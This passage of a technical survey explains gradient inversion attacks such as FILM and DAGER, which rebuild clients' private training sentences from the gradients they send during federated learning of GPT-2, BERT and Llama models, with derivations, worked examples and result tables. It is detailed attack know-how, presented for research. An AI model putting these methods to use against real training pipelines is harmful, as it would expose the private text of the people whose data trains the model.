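A reordering step then tries to improve the best sentence. For 200 rounds FILM cuts the sentence into phrases and shuffles them, and for another 200 it swaps, deletes or inserts single tokens. Each time it keeps the version with the lowest value of

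$$S(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\log P_\theta(x)\Big) + \beta\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x) \rVert$$

The first term is the model's perplexity on a candidate sentence of $n$ tokens, which is low for likely text. The second is $\beta$ times the size of the gradient the candidate would produce. Training sentences usually have smaller gradients than copies with one word swapped, dropped or added, presumably because the model already fits the originals.

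FILM therefore uses the client's gradient only for the word list and the maximum length. After that, it relies on the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. If the client wrote "the cat chased the mouse" and the model assigns a higher probability to "the mouse chased the cat", FILM's scoring cannot correct the error. GRAB also uses a beam search, but it ranks partial sentences by how well their gradients match the client's.

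### What FILM recovered

Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on GPT-2 base, which they trained to predict the next token on about 203,000 sentences from Wikipedia or 32,000 from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the company's emails. They used batches of 1 to 128 sentences. The table gives average ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores over 20 batches of each size.

| Sentences per batch | Wikipedia | Enron emails |
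|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 / 44 / 54 | 73 / 45 / 61 |
| 16 | 38 / 16 / 27 | 41 / 20 / 31 |
| 64 | 34 / 14 / 26 | 37 / 18 / 29 |
| 128 | 37 / 14 / 29 | 37 / 19 / 29 |

The FILM paper describes recovery at a batch size of one as near-perfect, but that is true only of the best of the 20 batches. On average, the attack recovered fewer than half of a sentence's word pairs. The test was also easier because Gupta and colleagues had removed sentences to which pretrained GPT-2 assigned very low probability, and those are the hardest to rebuild with a language model.

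FILM's scores barely change as the batch grows from 16 to 128 sentences. FILM needs to recover only one sentence, and a larger batch gives its output more sentences to resemble, so the flat scores don't show that batch size has no effect. At 128 sentences, the best Enron reconstruction followed an email about the dismissal of the company's finance chief nearly word for word, but gave the cost of his partnerships as "more than $1 billion" instead of $35 million. An attacker could not tell that the figure was wrong.

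FILM can recover more sentences by repeating the search with a penalty on phrases it has already produced. After 100 repetitions on a batch of 16, it had recovered about a third of the sentences with a ROUGE-L above 25, a low threshold. Only 7% of the generated sentences met that threshold, and Gupta and colleagues leave open how an attacker would identify them.

FILM takes under a minute per sentence on one graphics card. It works better as training goes on, whereas earlier work on images found well-trained models harder to attack. On single Wikipedia sentences, ROUGE-L averaged 41 with pretrained GPT-2 and 53 after fine-tuning on the private text. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gain to memorisation, but some of it may come from the model getting better at Wikipedia's style. The attack did about as well with 200,000 training sentences as with 5,000, and a model should memorise individual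 sentences less when it is trained on forty times as many.

Recovering the word list works the same way on every transformer, because they all look their tokens up in a table, but the beam search needs a model that predicts the next word. To attack BERT this way, an attacker would need a separate language model, which would not have memorised any of the client's text. Gupta and colleagues tested only GPT-2, and only on next-token prediction.

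### Models that use one table for input and output

Like FET, FILM loses its word list if the client freezes the embedding table.

A less obvious problem arises in models that use the same table twice, to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score the possible next tokens at the output. Researchers call this weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, describe it as common practice, and GPT-2 does it. The gradient of row $v$ then has a second part:

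$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \;+\; \sum_i \big(p_i(v) - y_i(v)\big)\, h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's final vector at position $i$, $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to $v$ as the next token, and $y_i(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. The softmax gives every token some probability, so every row is non-zero and the simple test returns the entire vocabulary.

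Gupta and colleagues do not discuss tying, although their formula for GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the input and output embeddings. They report perfect precision and recall for the word list on a batch of 16 sentences, which the non-zero test could not achieve on a tied gradient. They probably had the input part of the gradient separately, which a server attacking a tied model would not.

An attacker can still get a rough list of the words in the text from the sizes of the rows. The coefficients $p_i(v)$ are mostly tiny if $v$ never comes next, but if it does come next somewhere, at least one is close to $-1$ unless the model predicted $v$ confidently. Nearly every word of a sentence is the next word for some position, so the large rows mostly belong to those words. Fowl and colleagues applied a cut-off to the row sizes of GPT-2's gradient for 13,824 tokens and estimated word frequencies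 with 93.1% accuracy.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, took the 4,096 largest rows of GPT-2's gradient and tried to use a least-squares fit to discard tokens that were not in the input. The remaining candidates included 875 of the text's 906 tokens, a recall of 97%, but precision was only 21%. Keeping all 4,096 rows would have given the same precision, so the fit discarded almost nothing. On Pythia, a family of decoder-only models with separate input and output embedding tables, the non-zero test had perfect precision and 94% recall.

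The problem arises only when the loss comes from predicting words. A client that fine-tunes GPT-2 as a classifier adds a separate final layer, so the table serves only as input and its gradient stays at zero in the rows of unused words.

### Why attention gradients have low rank

DAGER needs neither the embedding gradient nor a language model. It uses the gradient of the query weights, $W_Q$, in the first two blocks. The queries are $Q = ZW_Q$, where $Z$ has one row per token in the batch. For the query of token $t$, entry $j$ is

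$$Q_{tj} = \sum_k Z_{tk}\,(W_Q)_{kj}$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weight $(W_Q)_{kj}$ changes $Q_{tj}$ by $Z_{tk}\,\delta$ for every token $t$, and leaves the other columns of $Q$ alone. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (W_Q)_{kj}} = \sum_t Z_{tk}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q_{tj}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

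The matrix on the left is the gradient the client sends. Each of its columns is a weighted sum of the $b$ token vectors in $Z$, where $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The gradient's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is therefore at most $b$. For a batch of 96 tokens on GPT-2, the gradient is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 96.

The same derivation works for the key and value weights and for any block, with $Z$ as that block's input. It doesn't use the attention mask, so it holds for both encoders and decoders.

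The server receives only the product, and a low-rank matrix can be split into two factors in infinitely many ways. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) explains that the earlier attack SPEAR found the right split for simpler networks by using the zeros produced by ReLU, a common activation function. *DAGER* instead uses the fact that text consists of tokens from a known list.

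### The theorem behind the span check

Multiplying by $Z^{\top}$ confines the gradient's columns to the space that the token vectors span. DAGER's main theorem states when they fill it. If $b < d$ and $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank $b$, then

$$\mathrm{colspan}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q}\right) = \mathrm{rowspan}(Z)$$

The left side is the set of all weighted sums of the gradient's columns, which the server can compute. The right side is the set of all weighted sums of the client's token vectors.

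Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of rows of $Z$, so the gradient's column space lies inside the row space of $Z$. Because $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ has full rank $b$, multiplying by it preserves the rank of $Z^{\top}$. The two spaces therefore have the same dimension, so they are equal.

Every token vector in the batch therefore lies in the column span of the gradient. The attacker can check whether any given candidate vector also lies in that span.

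### A worked example

Take a model with $d = 3$ and a batch of two tokens with embeddings $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Suppose the gradients at their queries are $(1,2,0)$ and $(3,-1,0)$. The client computes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0\\ 3&-1&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0\\ 3&-1&0\\ 4&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and sends the matrix on the right. Its columns are $(1,3,4)$, $(2,-1,1)$ and $(0,0,0)$. None of them is an embedding from the batch, but they span the plane $x + y - z = 0$, which contains both embeddings. The distance of a candidate from this plane is $|x+y-z|/\sqrt{3}$.

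| Candidate | In the batch? | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | 0 | passes |
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | 0 | passes |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | 1.15 | fails |
| (1, 1, 2) | no | 0 | passes |

The last candidate, $(1,1,2)$, is the sum of the two real embeddings, so it lies in the plane although the client never used it. The same is true of every other linear combination of the two, so the plane contains infinitely many vectors that the client never used. But the attacker knows that each real vector comes from a token in the vocabulary, so $(1,1,2)$ causes a mistake only if it is the embedding of some token.

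A wrong vector is unlikely to pass the span check by chance in a real model, where the span leaves many more dimensions uncovered. A vector has to satisfy one equation to pass in the example, but at least $768 - 96 = 672$ with 96 tokens on GPT-2. DAGER includes a second theorem, that a random vector lies in the span with probability zero when $b < d$.

### Where the two conditions can fail

When $b \geq d$, the token vectors usually span the whole space, so every candidate passes the span check. The attack therefore works on batches of up to about 768 tokens for GPT-2 base and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger models have wider vectors, so the attack can recover larger batches from them.

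The full-rank condition ensures that every real embedding passes the check. Suppose the second token in the example had a query gradient of $(0,0,0)$. The gradient's columns would then be $(1,0,1)$, $(2,0,2)$ and $(0,0,0)$, which span only a line, and the real embedding $(0,1,1)$ would fail. If the two query gradients were $(1,2,0)$ and $(2,4,0)$, the columns would all be multiples of $(1,2,3)$, and both real embeddings would fail.

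DAGER argues that the condition holds for any loss that depends on every input token. In a decoder, the first token of a sentence is an exception because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is one whatever its query, so its query gradient is exactly zero and its input vector adds nothing to the gradient of $W_Q$. It does contribute to the gradient of the value weights, and the theorem applies there too. DAGER recovered first words on GPT-2 anyway, probably because the usual GPT-2 code stores the query, key and value weights as one matrix.

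The attack does not need labels, sentence lengths or second derivatives. It recovered over 99% of the words and word pairs in batches of 16 film reviews on GPT-2 with ReLU activations, and did so again when an artificial loss replaced the classification loss.

The low-rank identity also explains why DAGER still works when clients take several local steps. If the embedding table stays frozen, the first block receives the same $Z$ at every step. The weight change is then $Z^{\top}$ times a sum of query gradients, so its columns still lie in the row span of $Z$. But the second block's inputs shift as the weights change, so a high learning rate weakens the attack.

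### From vectors to tokens

DAGER runs the check on every token in the vocabulary. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding, so DAGER tests every token at every position to find where each one can occur. In Llama, position enters only inside attention, so one pass over the vocabulary gives the tokens but not their order. For sentences of up to 20 tokens, GPT-2 needs about a million checks, and each runs only the model's embedding step.

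Because computers round numbers, a real token's vector never lies exactly in the span of the gradient's columns. DAGER computes perpendicular unit vectors that span those columns, drops directions so weak that they are probably rounding error, and measures each candidate's distance from the span of the remaining directions. A token passes if its distance is below 0.00001. Kalikman and colleagues consider such a cut-off brittle, because coarser rounding or deliberate noise in the gradient can push real tokens past it.

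Some wrong tokens pass too. With 32 sentences and 391 tokens on GPT-2, the check left almost 300 candidates for the first word, although there were at most 32 correct ones. Real embeddings are not random vectors, and the added position vectors create coincidences. Suppose the batch has "the" in positions 1 and 3 and "police" in position 3. Writing $p_1$ and $p_3$ for the position vectors,

$$\text{police} + p_1 = (\text{police} + p_3) + (\text{the} + p_1) - (\text{the} + p_3)$$

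All three terms on the right are in the batch, so "police" also passes in position 1. The model normalises its vectors before attention, which complicates the sum, but such sums probably account for many of the extra candidates. In a large batch, almost any word that occurs somewhere could pass as a first word.

### From tokens to sentences

Even a perfect first check would not show which tokens belong to the same sentence. With eight sentences of twelve tokens each, there are up to eight candidates at each position and up to $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, ways to combine them.

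DAGER therefore repeats the check one block later. It runs a candidate sentence through the first block and tests the resulting vectors against the span of the second block's query gradient. Each vector now depends on the other words that its position attends to. If the client wrote "police killed the gunman" and the attacker tries "police killed a gunman", the vector for "gunman" changes and should fall outside the span. The cut-off here is looser, at 0.001. In the batch of 32, adding this check reduced the candidates for the first word to exactly the correct 32.

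The check is the same for every architecture, but the attention mask determines how much of a sentence the attacker must guess before running it. The attacker can check a sentence one word at a time in a decoder, but only as a whole in an encoder.

### When the batch has too many tokens

According to *SOMP* (2026), DAGER becomes unstable as the gradient approaches full rank. DAGER partly avoids this by keeping at most $d - 20$ directions, so that some candidates still fail the span check. This limit raised its ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 from 0 to 30 on 128 CoLA sentences.

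Shrikanth and colleagues extend FILM by making closer use of the gradient. Their attacker is another client, who subtracts its own contribution from the server's update to get the other clients' average gradient. Like FILM, the attack takes the word list from the embedding gradient and builds sentences by beam search, but it scores each next word against the gradient of the output table as well as by its likelihood. It then checks whether each finished sentence's gradient is present in the total, subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass, and searches what remains.

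On Pythia with $d = 768$, the attack recovered 100 of 128 film-review snippets exactly (2,048 tokens in total) and accepted no wrong ones. The first pass found 51. Without the language model's score it recovered 48, and without the gradient's score it recovered none. FILM's beam search has no such gradient score, which probably explains much of its weakness on large batches. On longer texts the attack accepts some wrong sentences, and its precision falls to 67% at 96 tokens per sentence. It is strongest on models like Pythia, whose attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel.

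In these experiments, neither FILM nor DAGER recovered any sentence exactly, even when the batch had far fewer than $d$ tokens. The DAGER result conflicts with other tests. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) found that DAGER recovered single sentences almost perfectly, and Kalikman and colleagues treat it as a strong baseline on undefended decoders. The scoring may explain part of the difference. In next-token training, DAGER misses the last token of each sentence, and a sentence that lacks only that token does not count as exact.

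## Why are decoder-only models the easiest to search?

In a decoder-only model, each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so an attacker can test the beginning of a sentence without knowing how it ends. DAGER rebuilds text this way, one word at a time, and drops a wrong beginning once it fails the check. It recovered batches of short sentences almost perfectly, with up to 32 sentences per batch on GPT-2 and up to 128 on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

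### Testing the start of a sentence

DAGER's second check uses the vectors that enter the second block. Let $f_i(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ be the vector at position $i$ for the sentence $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The causal mask in the first block hides later words, so

$$f_i(s_1,\dots,s_n) = f_i(s_1,\dots,s_i)$$

Suppose the client wrote "police killed the gunman". An attacker who guesses "police killed" can run the second check on the vector for "killed" without knowing the words that follow. If the guess is right, the client computed the same vector, so that vector lies in the span, up to rounding error.

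The check also needs wrong guesses to produce different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they do in causal decoders. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one any two different prompts have different vectors at their last position. The proof treats the gap between these vectors as a function of the model's weights. The function is smooth enough that it is zero either everywhere or only on a negligible set of weights, and for any two prompts there are weights that make it non-zero. GPT-2 meets the proof's conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector.

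The SIPIT algorithm uses this result to recover prompts from a model's internal vectors, which an attacker might get from a leaked cache. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the second position. DAGER's attacker has less information, because the gradient gives only the space spanned by all the batch's vectors together. A wrong prefix gives a new vector, but the proof does not rule out that this vector also lies in that space. This is unlikely when the batch has far fewer tokens than the model has dimensions.

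### Rebuilding a batch of two sentences

Suppose the client's batch also contains "nurses treated the driver", and the first check has found the right words for each position. DAGER starts with the candidates for the first word. At each later position, it appends every candidate for that position to every surviving prefix and keeps the results that pass the second check.

| Position | Candidate words | Prefixes tested | Prefixes kept |
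|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | police, nurses | 2 | police; nurses |
| 2 | killed, treated | 4 | police killed; nurses treated |
| 3 | the | 2 | police killed the; nurses treated the |
| 4 | gunman, driver | 4 | police killed the gunman; nurses treated the driver |

The gradient has no record of which sentence each vector came from, but the sentences can still be separated because each vector depends on the earlier words in its sentence. "Police treated" fails because its vector for "treated" depends on "police", and the client only computed one that depends on "nurses". The word "the" is a single candidate in the first check, but it has two different vectors at the second block, one for each sentence. If two sentences begin with the same words, DAGER keeps one shared prefix until they diverge and then keeps both continuations.

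A wrong first word usually does little harm if the right one is also on the list. If "driver" passes the first check in position 1 by coincidence, its vector at the second block should fall outside the span. Even if it passes there too, "driver killed" and "driver treated" should fail at the next step. Losing the right first word is much worse. If the check rejects "police", every later vector in that sentence is wrong because each one mixes in the wrong first word, so the attacker can't skip the gap and resume at "killed". Kalikman and colleagues found that TIGER, which also rebuilds decoder text from left to right, often fails on the rest of a sentence after a wrong first token.

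DAGER stops when it cannot extend any prefix. It then ranks the sequences it has found by their distance from the second block's span and returns the best $B$ distinct ones. It does not need the sentence lengths in advance, because a finished sentence has no valid next word.

### How the search grows

Suppose a batch has eight sentences of twelve tokens each and the first check leaves only the correct tokens. DAGER then tests eight first tokens and at most 64 extensions at each of the other eleven positions, or at most 712 prefixes in total. Testing whole sentences could take up to 69 billion attempts.

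For models such as GPT-2, which add position vectors to the embeddings, *DAGER* gives the running time as

$$\mathcal{O}\big(P^2BVd^2 + d^3 + P^3B^3d^2\big)$$

where $P$ is the length of the longest sentence, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $d$ the hidden dimension. The first term is the cost of checking every token in the vocabulary at every position. The second is the cost of computing the span from the gradient. The third covers the left-to-right search, in which about $B$ prefixes meet about $B$ candidate words at each position. Doubling the batch size or the sentence length multiplies this last term by eight.

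Llama's first check does not show where a token occurs, so the attack has to combine every prefix with every token in the batch. This moves a factor of $P$ from the first term to the third. In the example above, the attack has to check up to 8,544 prefixes, which is still a small search.

These formulas assume that the number of candidates per position stays proportional to the batch size $B$. In practice it was between one and ten times $B$. The bound is also loose because it includes $PBd^2$ operations for each span check, while projecting a vector onto $PB$ unit vectors takes only about $2PBd$ multiplications.

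On GPT-2, the attack took at most about eight minutes per batch on one graphics card, but on Llama 2 a batch of 128 film reviews took more than five hours, 4.7 times as long as a batch of 64.

### How much DAGER recovered

*DAGER*'s main experiments used pretrained models with a new final layer that sorts sentences into two classes. Each score is an average over 100 batches. On GPT-2 base with one to eight sentences per batch, ROUGE-1 was 100 in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and batch size, and 99.3 in the other. The table shows ROUGE-1 for larger batches.

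| Dataset | Typical length in words | Model | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 4–9 | GPT-2 base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| CoLA | 4–9 | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | 4–13 | GPT-2 base | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2 | 4–13 | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10–27 | GPT-2 base | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10–27 | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

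The attack recovered word order nearly as well as the words themselves, because it accepts a prefix only if its words are in the right order. With Llama 2, ROUGE-2 was at least 97.8 on all three datasets at a batch size of 128.

The attack on GPT-2 failed earliest on Rotten Tomatoes, which has the longest sentences, so what matters is the total number of tokens, $b$, not the number of sentences. As $b$ approaches $d$, the span check rejects fewer wrong candidates.

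DAGER limits the span to $d - 20$ directions for such batches, which also cuts out real vectors. The running times suggest that this is how the attack usually failed on the largest batches. On GPT-2, it took 10.2 hours for 100 batches of 32 film reviews but only 1.4 hours for 100 batches of 64, because it often found no tokens to extend.

### Why wider models leak more

DAGER should fail when the average sentence length exceeds the hidden dimension divided by the batch size, because $b$ then exceeds $d$. This estimate matches the Rotten Tomatoes results well.

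| Model | $d$ | Limit with 64 sentences | ROUGE-1 | Limit with 128 sentences | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 768 | 12 tokens | 2.8 | 6 tokens | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 20 tokens | 44.1 | 10 tokens | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 64 tokens | 97.9 | 32 tokens | 99.7 |

GPT-2 large with 64 reviews gets an intermediate score because its limit of 20 tokens falls in the middle of the dataset's usual range of lengths, so some batches fit and others do not.

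*DAGER* describes the decline beyond the limit as gradual, although the score on GPT-2 base drops from 98.0 to 2.8 when the batch size doubles. That doubling skips most of the range in which a gradual decline would be visible, but the SST-2 results cover part of it. With 64 sentences, the score on GPT-2 base was 92.9, or 75.0 when the experiment counted every full-rank gradient as a failure. About a quarter of the batches had therefore probably reached the limit, and DAGER still recovered much of their text.

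The two GPT-2 models give a cleaner test of width than a comparison with Llama 2, which also handles positions differently. GPT-2 large has three times as many layers as the base model, but DAGER uses only the first two blocks, so the extra depth should not matter. The attack also scored above 99 on versions of Llama 3 with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a larger vocabulary did not hurt it.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has a hidden dimension of 8,192, enough for an attack on 128 sentences averaging almost 64 tokens each. However, an attacker may not be willing to wait for such a search, given how long it took on Llama 2.

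### Long texts and other tests

One long text is no harder to recover than many short ones, as long as its tokens fit within the model's embedding dimension. In a single experiment, *DAGER* used GPT-2 base on documents from the European Court of Human Rights, attacked one at a time. Each was cut to 512 tokens, which is two-thirds of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. DAGER recovered them perfectly, while LAMP's ROUGE-1 was 10.1.

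Other researchers found batches of long texts harder to reconstruct. *SOMP* reimplemented DAGER and ran it on IMDb film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a decoder-only model with six billion weights.

| Reviews per batch | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 58.4 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 39.2 |

GPT-J is as wide as Llama 2, so four reviews use at most half of its dimensions, and the token limit cannot explain the drop at that batch size. In the sample outputs, DAGER often merged reviews with similar openings, and sometimes returned one review twice and missed another. This probably happens because two long prefixes that differ in only a word or two give very similar vectors for the next word, so a word from one review can pass as the continuation of the other.

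In the same test, DAGER scored a puzzling 68.2 on ROUGE-1 against GPT-2 base with eight reviews. Eight reviews contain more tokens than GPT-2 has dimensions (768) if they average more than 96 tokens each, as IMDb reviews usually do, and in theory the attack should then have recovered almost nothing. The reviews may have been much shorter than the 512-token cap, or the reimplementation may differ from the original in a way that affects the result.

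Kalikman and colleagues also reran DAGER on the four-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. With 16-token passages and next-token prediction, DAGER's ROUGE-1 was 93.7 for one passage and 85.8 for eight, even though eight passages have only 128 tokens and Gemma's hidden dimension is 2,560. The original cut-off for the second check rejected correct words on this model, so they had to make it a hundred times looser. Prefix recovery is exact in theory, but the cut-off needs tuning for each model, and the near-perfect scores on GPT-2 and Llama 2 partly reflect cut-offs that suited those models.

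### The last token

When the client trains on next-token prediction, the span check cannot recover the last token of a sentence, even if the model receives that token as input. In "police killed the gunman", no token follows "gunman", so the loss does not use the output at position 4. The causal mask also keeps the three earlier positions from attending to "gunman", so that input cannot affect their predictions.

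The gradient of $W_Q$ is a sum with one term per token. The term for "gunman", the last token, is zero because the loss does not depend on its query, so the sum contains no information about its vector. The key and value gradients also omit it, because the loss does not depend on its key or value either. Kalikman and colleagues exclude the last token from their scores for every attack on decoders.

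The final word still affects other parts of the gradient. "Gunman" is the correct answer at the third position, so it changes the output layer's gradient, where an attacker could look for it. If the client adds an end-of-text marker to each sentence, the marker comes last and the final word becomes recoverable. Classification avoids the problem because GPT-2's classifier usually uses the vector at the last position, which depends on every word.

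### Undisturbed gradients from one client

All of these results assume that the server receives the gradient without added noise and sees each client's update separately. Meerza and colleagues state the second assumption for their attack by excluding secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

Summing the clients' updates does not necessarily stop the search. In FedSGD all clients start from the same weights, so the sum of their gradients has the same structure as one gradient over all their sentences. Ten clients with 96 tokens each make a batch of 960 tokens, which is more than GPT-2 base's 768 dimensions but less than a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096. With Llama 2, an attacker could in principle still recover sentences, but would not know which client wrote each one. A hundred such clients make a batch of 9,600 tokens, more than even the 8,192 dimensions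 of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

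## Why does bidirectional context make encoders harder to search?

The left-to-right search works because the causal mask hides later words, so an attacker can check the beginning of a sentence on its own. An encoder has no such mask, so from the second block onwards every vector depends on every word of its sentence. An unfinished guess therefore gives vectors that the client never computed, even if each guessed word is right. On BERT, DAGER can't run its second check until it has a complete candidate sentence, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with sentence length.

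### Whole sentences instead of prefixes

Suppose the client wrote "police killed the gunman" and the attacker has correctly guessed "police killed". In GPT-2, this prefix passes the second check. In BERT, the client's vector for "killed" draws on all four words, but the attacker's draws on only two, so the attacker's vector should fall outside the span and the correct guess fails. Filling the other two places with arbitrary words doesn't help, because their values enter the average too.

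Encoders are harder for DAGER to search because there are so many sentences to check. Bidirectional context doesn't weaken either of its checks. The vectors entering the first block depend only on a token and its position, so the first check lists the candidate words for each position in BERT just as it does in GPT-2. The second check is, if anything, stricter on a complete sentence, because one wrong word changes the vector at every position and every vector has to pass.

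Take a batch of eight sentences with 20 tokens each, and assume the first check leaves only the eight correct tokens at each position. In a decoder, the left-to-right search tests at most 1,224 prefixes. In an encoder, the attacker may have to test

$$8^{20} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$$

complete sentences. At a million tests per second, the decoder search would take about a millisecond and the encoder search about 36,500 years.

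*DAGER* gives the running time for encoders as

$$\mathcal{O}\big(P^2BVd^2 + d^3 + B^PP^2d^2\big)$$

The first two terms are the same as for GPT-2, but the last has the sentence length $P$ as an exponent. Doubling the batch size multiplies this term by $2^P$, about a million for 20 tokens, compared with a factor of eight for a decoder. Each additional token multiplies the encoder's last term by roughly the batch size.

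Even this formula underestimates the search time, because it treats the number of candidates per position as proportional to $B$ and drops the constant, which is also raised to the power $P$. If the first check leaves twice as many candidates as there are sentences, a 20-token search takes about a million times as long. Meerza and colleagues instead overestimate the search time, giving DAGER's complexity on encoders as $V^P$, which is about $5 \times 10^{89}$ for BERT's vocabulary and 20 tokens. That would be right only for an attacker who skipped the first check.

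### How DAGER narrows the search

DAGER uses several shortcuts to make the encoder search feasible. One relies on the marker that BERT places at the end of every sentence. If this marker passes the first check at some position, a sentence in the batch ends there. The attacker can therefore learn the sentence lengths and start with the shortest sentence, which has the fewest combinations to search.

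Once DAGER has found a sentence, it removes that sentence's words from the candidate lists. Suppose the batch contains "nurses went home" and "police killed the gunman". The first three positions have two candidates each, so the attacker tests up to eight three-word sentences to find "nurses went home". Deleting its words leaves one candidate at each position, and the longer sentence needs only one test. However, the published pseudocode stores each list without duplicates. If two sentences had "the" in the same position, finding one would delete the word for both, which, if the pseudocode is followed literally, could make the longer sentence unrecoverable.

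DAGER also keeps only the $B$ tokens closest to the span at each position, which discards most of the tokens that passed by coincidence. It tests at most ten million combinations for each sentence length, drawn at random if there are more. It then returns the distinct sequences whose vectors lie closest to the second block's span, even if none of them passed.

The cap determines which batches DAGER can search completely. If every position has $B$ candidates, ten million tests are enough to search sentences up to the following lengths.

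| Sentences per batch | Combinations for length $P$ | Longest sentence searched completely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2^P$ | 23 tokens |
| 4 | $4^P$ | 11 tokens |
| 8 | $8^P$ | 7 tokens |
| 16 | $16^P$ | 5 tokens |

Beyond these lengths, the attack depends on luck unless shorter sentences have already shortened the lists. For eight sentences of 20 tokens each, ten million random draws cover about one in 115 billion combinations.

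### DAGER's results on BERT

The BERT experiments used the same setup as those on GPT-2. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

| Dataset | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| SST-2 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.6 / 93.0 | 74.1 / 59.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 96.5 | 66.8 / 50.1 | 37.1 / 11.4 |

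Single sentences are easy because the first check leaves one word per position, so there is only one sentence to test. For larger batches, the scores closely follow the cap. With two sentences, the search covers nearly every film review in Rotten Tomatoes, most of which have 10 to 27 words. With four, it can no longer cover most of them, and ROUGE-1 drops by about 31 points. Scores on CoLA, which has shorter sentences, stay high until there are eight in a batch. At that size, scores are higher on SST-2 than on CoLA, although SST-2's sentences can be longer. This is probably because SST-2 includes many snippets a few words long, which DAGER finds early and removes from the lists.

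Even when DAGER's search fails, the sequences it returns contain many of the client's words, because it takes them from the right lists. But the sequences can mix up the sentences. This is probably why ROUGE-1 on eight film reviews is 37.1 while ROUGE-2 is only 11.4.

The next table compares BERT with GPT-2 on batches of eight sentences. The times are for 100 batches.

| Dataset | BERT, ROUGE-1 | BERT, hours | GPT-2, ROUGE-1 | GPT-2, hours |
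|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 67.8 | 19.4 | 100 | 2.8 |
| SST-2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 37.1 | 195.0 | 100 | 3.5 |

An attack on eight film reviews took nearly two hours on BERT and about two minutes on GPT-2. The BERT attack would have taken far longer without the cap. For single sentences, the attack was faster on BERT, where 100 reviews took about six minutes, compared with 1.8 hours on GPT-2.

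DAGER still recovered more text from BERT than gradient matching did. On eight film reviews, LAMP, a gradient-matching attack, scored 27.3 on ROUGE-1 and 2.0 on ROUGE-2, although it took less than half as long as DAGER. *DAGER* reports no BERT results for more than eight sentences and describes much larger batches as nearly impossible to search thoroughly.

These failures probably don't mean that BERT's gradient lacks the text. BERT base and GPT-2 base both have 768 dimensions, and eight film reviews contain far fewer tokens than that. DAGER perfectly recovered twice as many reviews on GPT-2 as on BERT. The spans in BERT should be just as informative, but the attacker has no computationally efficient way to find the sentences that fit them.

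### What position encoding adds

BERT's learned position vectors help the attacker because they let the first check produce a separate word list for each position. Feng and colleagues argue that gradient matching recovers word order poorly because these vectors contribute little compared with the token embeddings. But even a small position vector is enough for the span check, as long as it moves a misplaced token outside the span by more than the cut-off.

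With rotary encoding, as in Llama, the first check returns only a bag of tokens, without their order. This is a minor problem in a decoder, because the left-to-right search still puts the tokens in order with modest extra computation.

In an encoder the missing positions matter far more, because the attacker must now guess the order as well as the sentence each word belongs to. Kalikman and colleagues calculate how many ways there are to arrange the tokens of $B$ sentences with $T$ tokens each:

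$$\frac{(BT)!}{B!}$$

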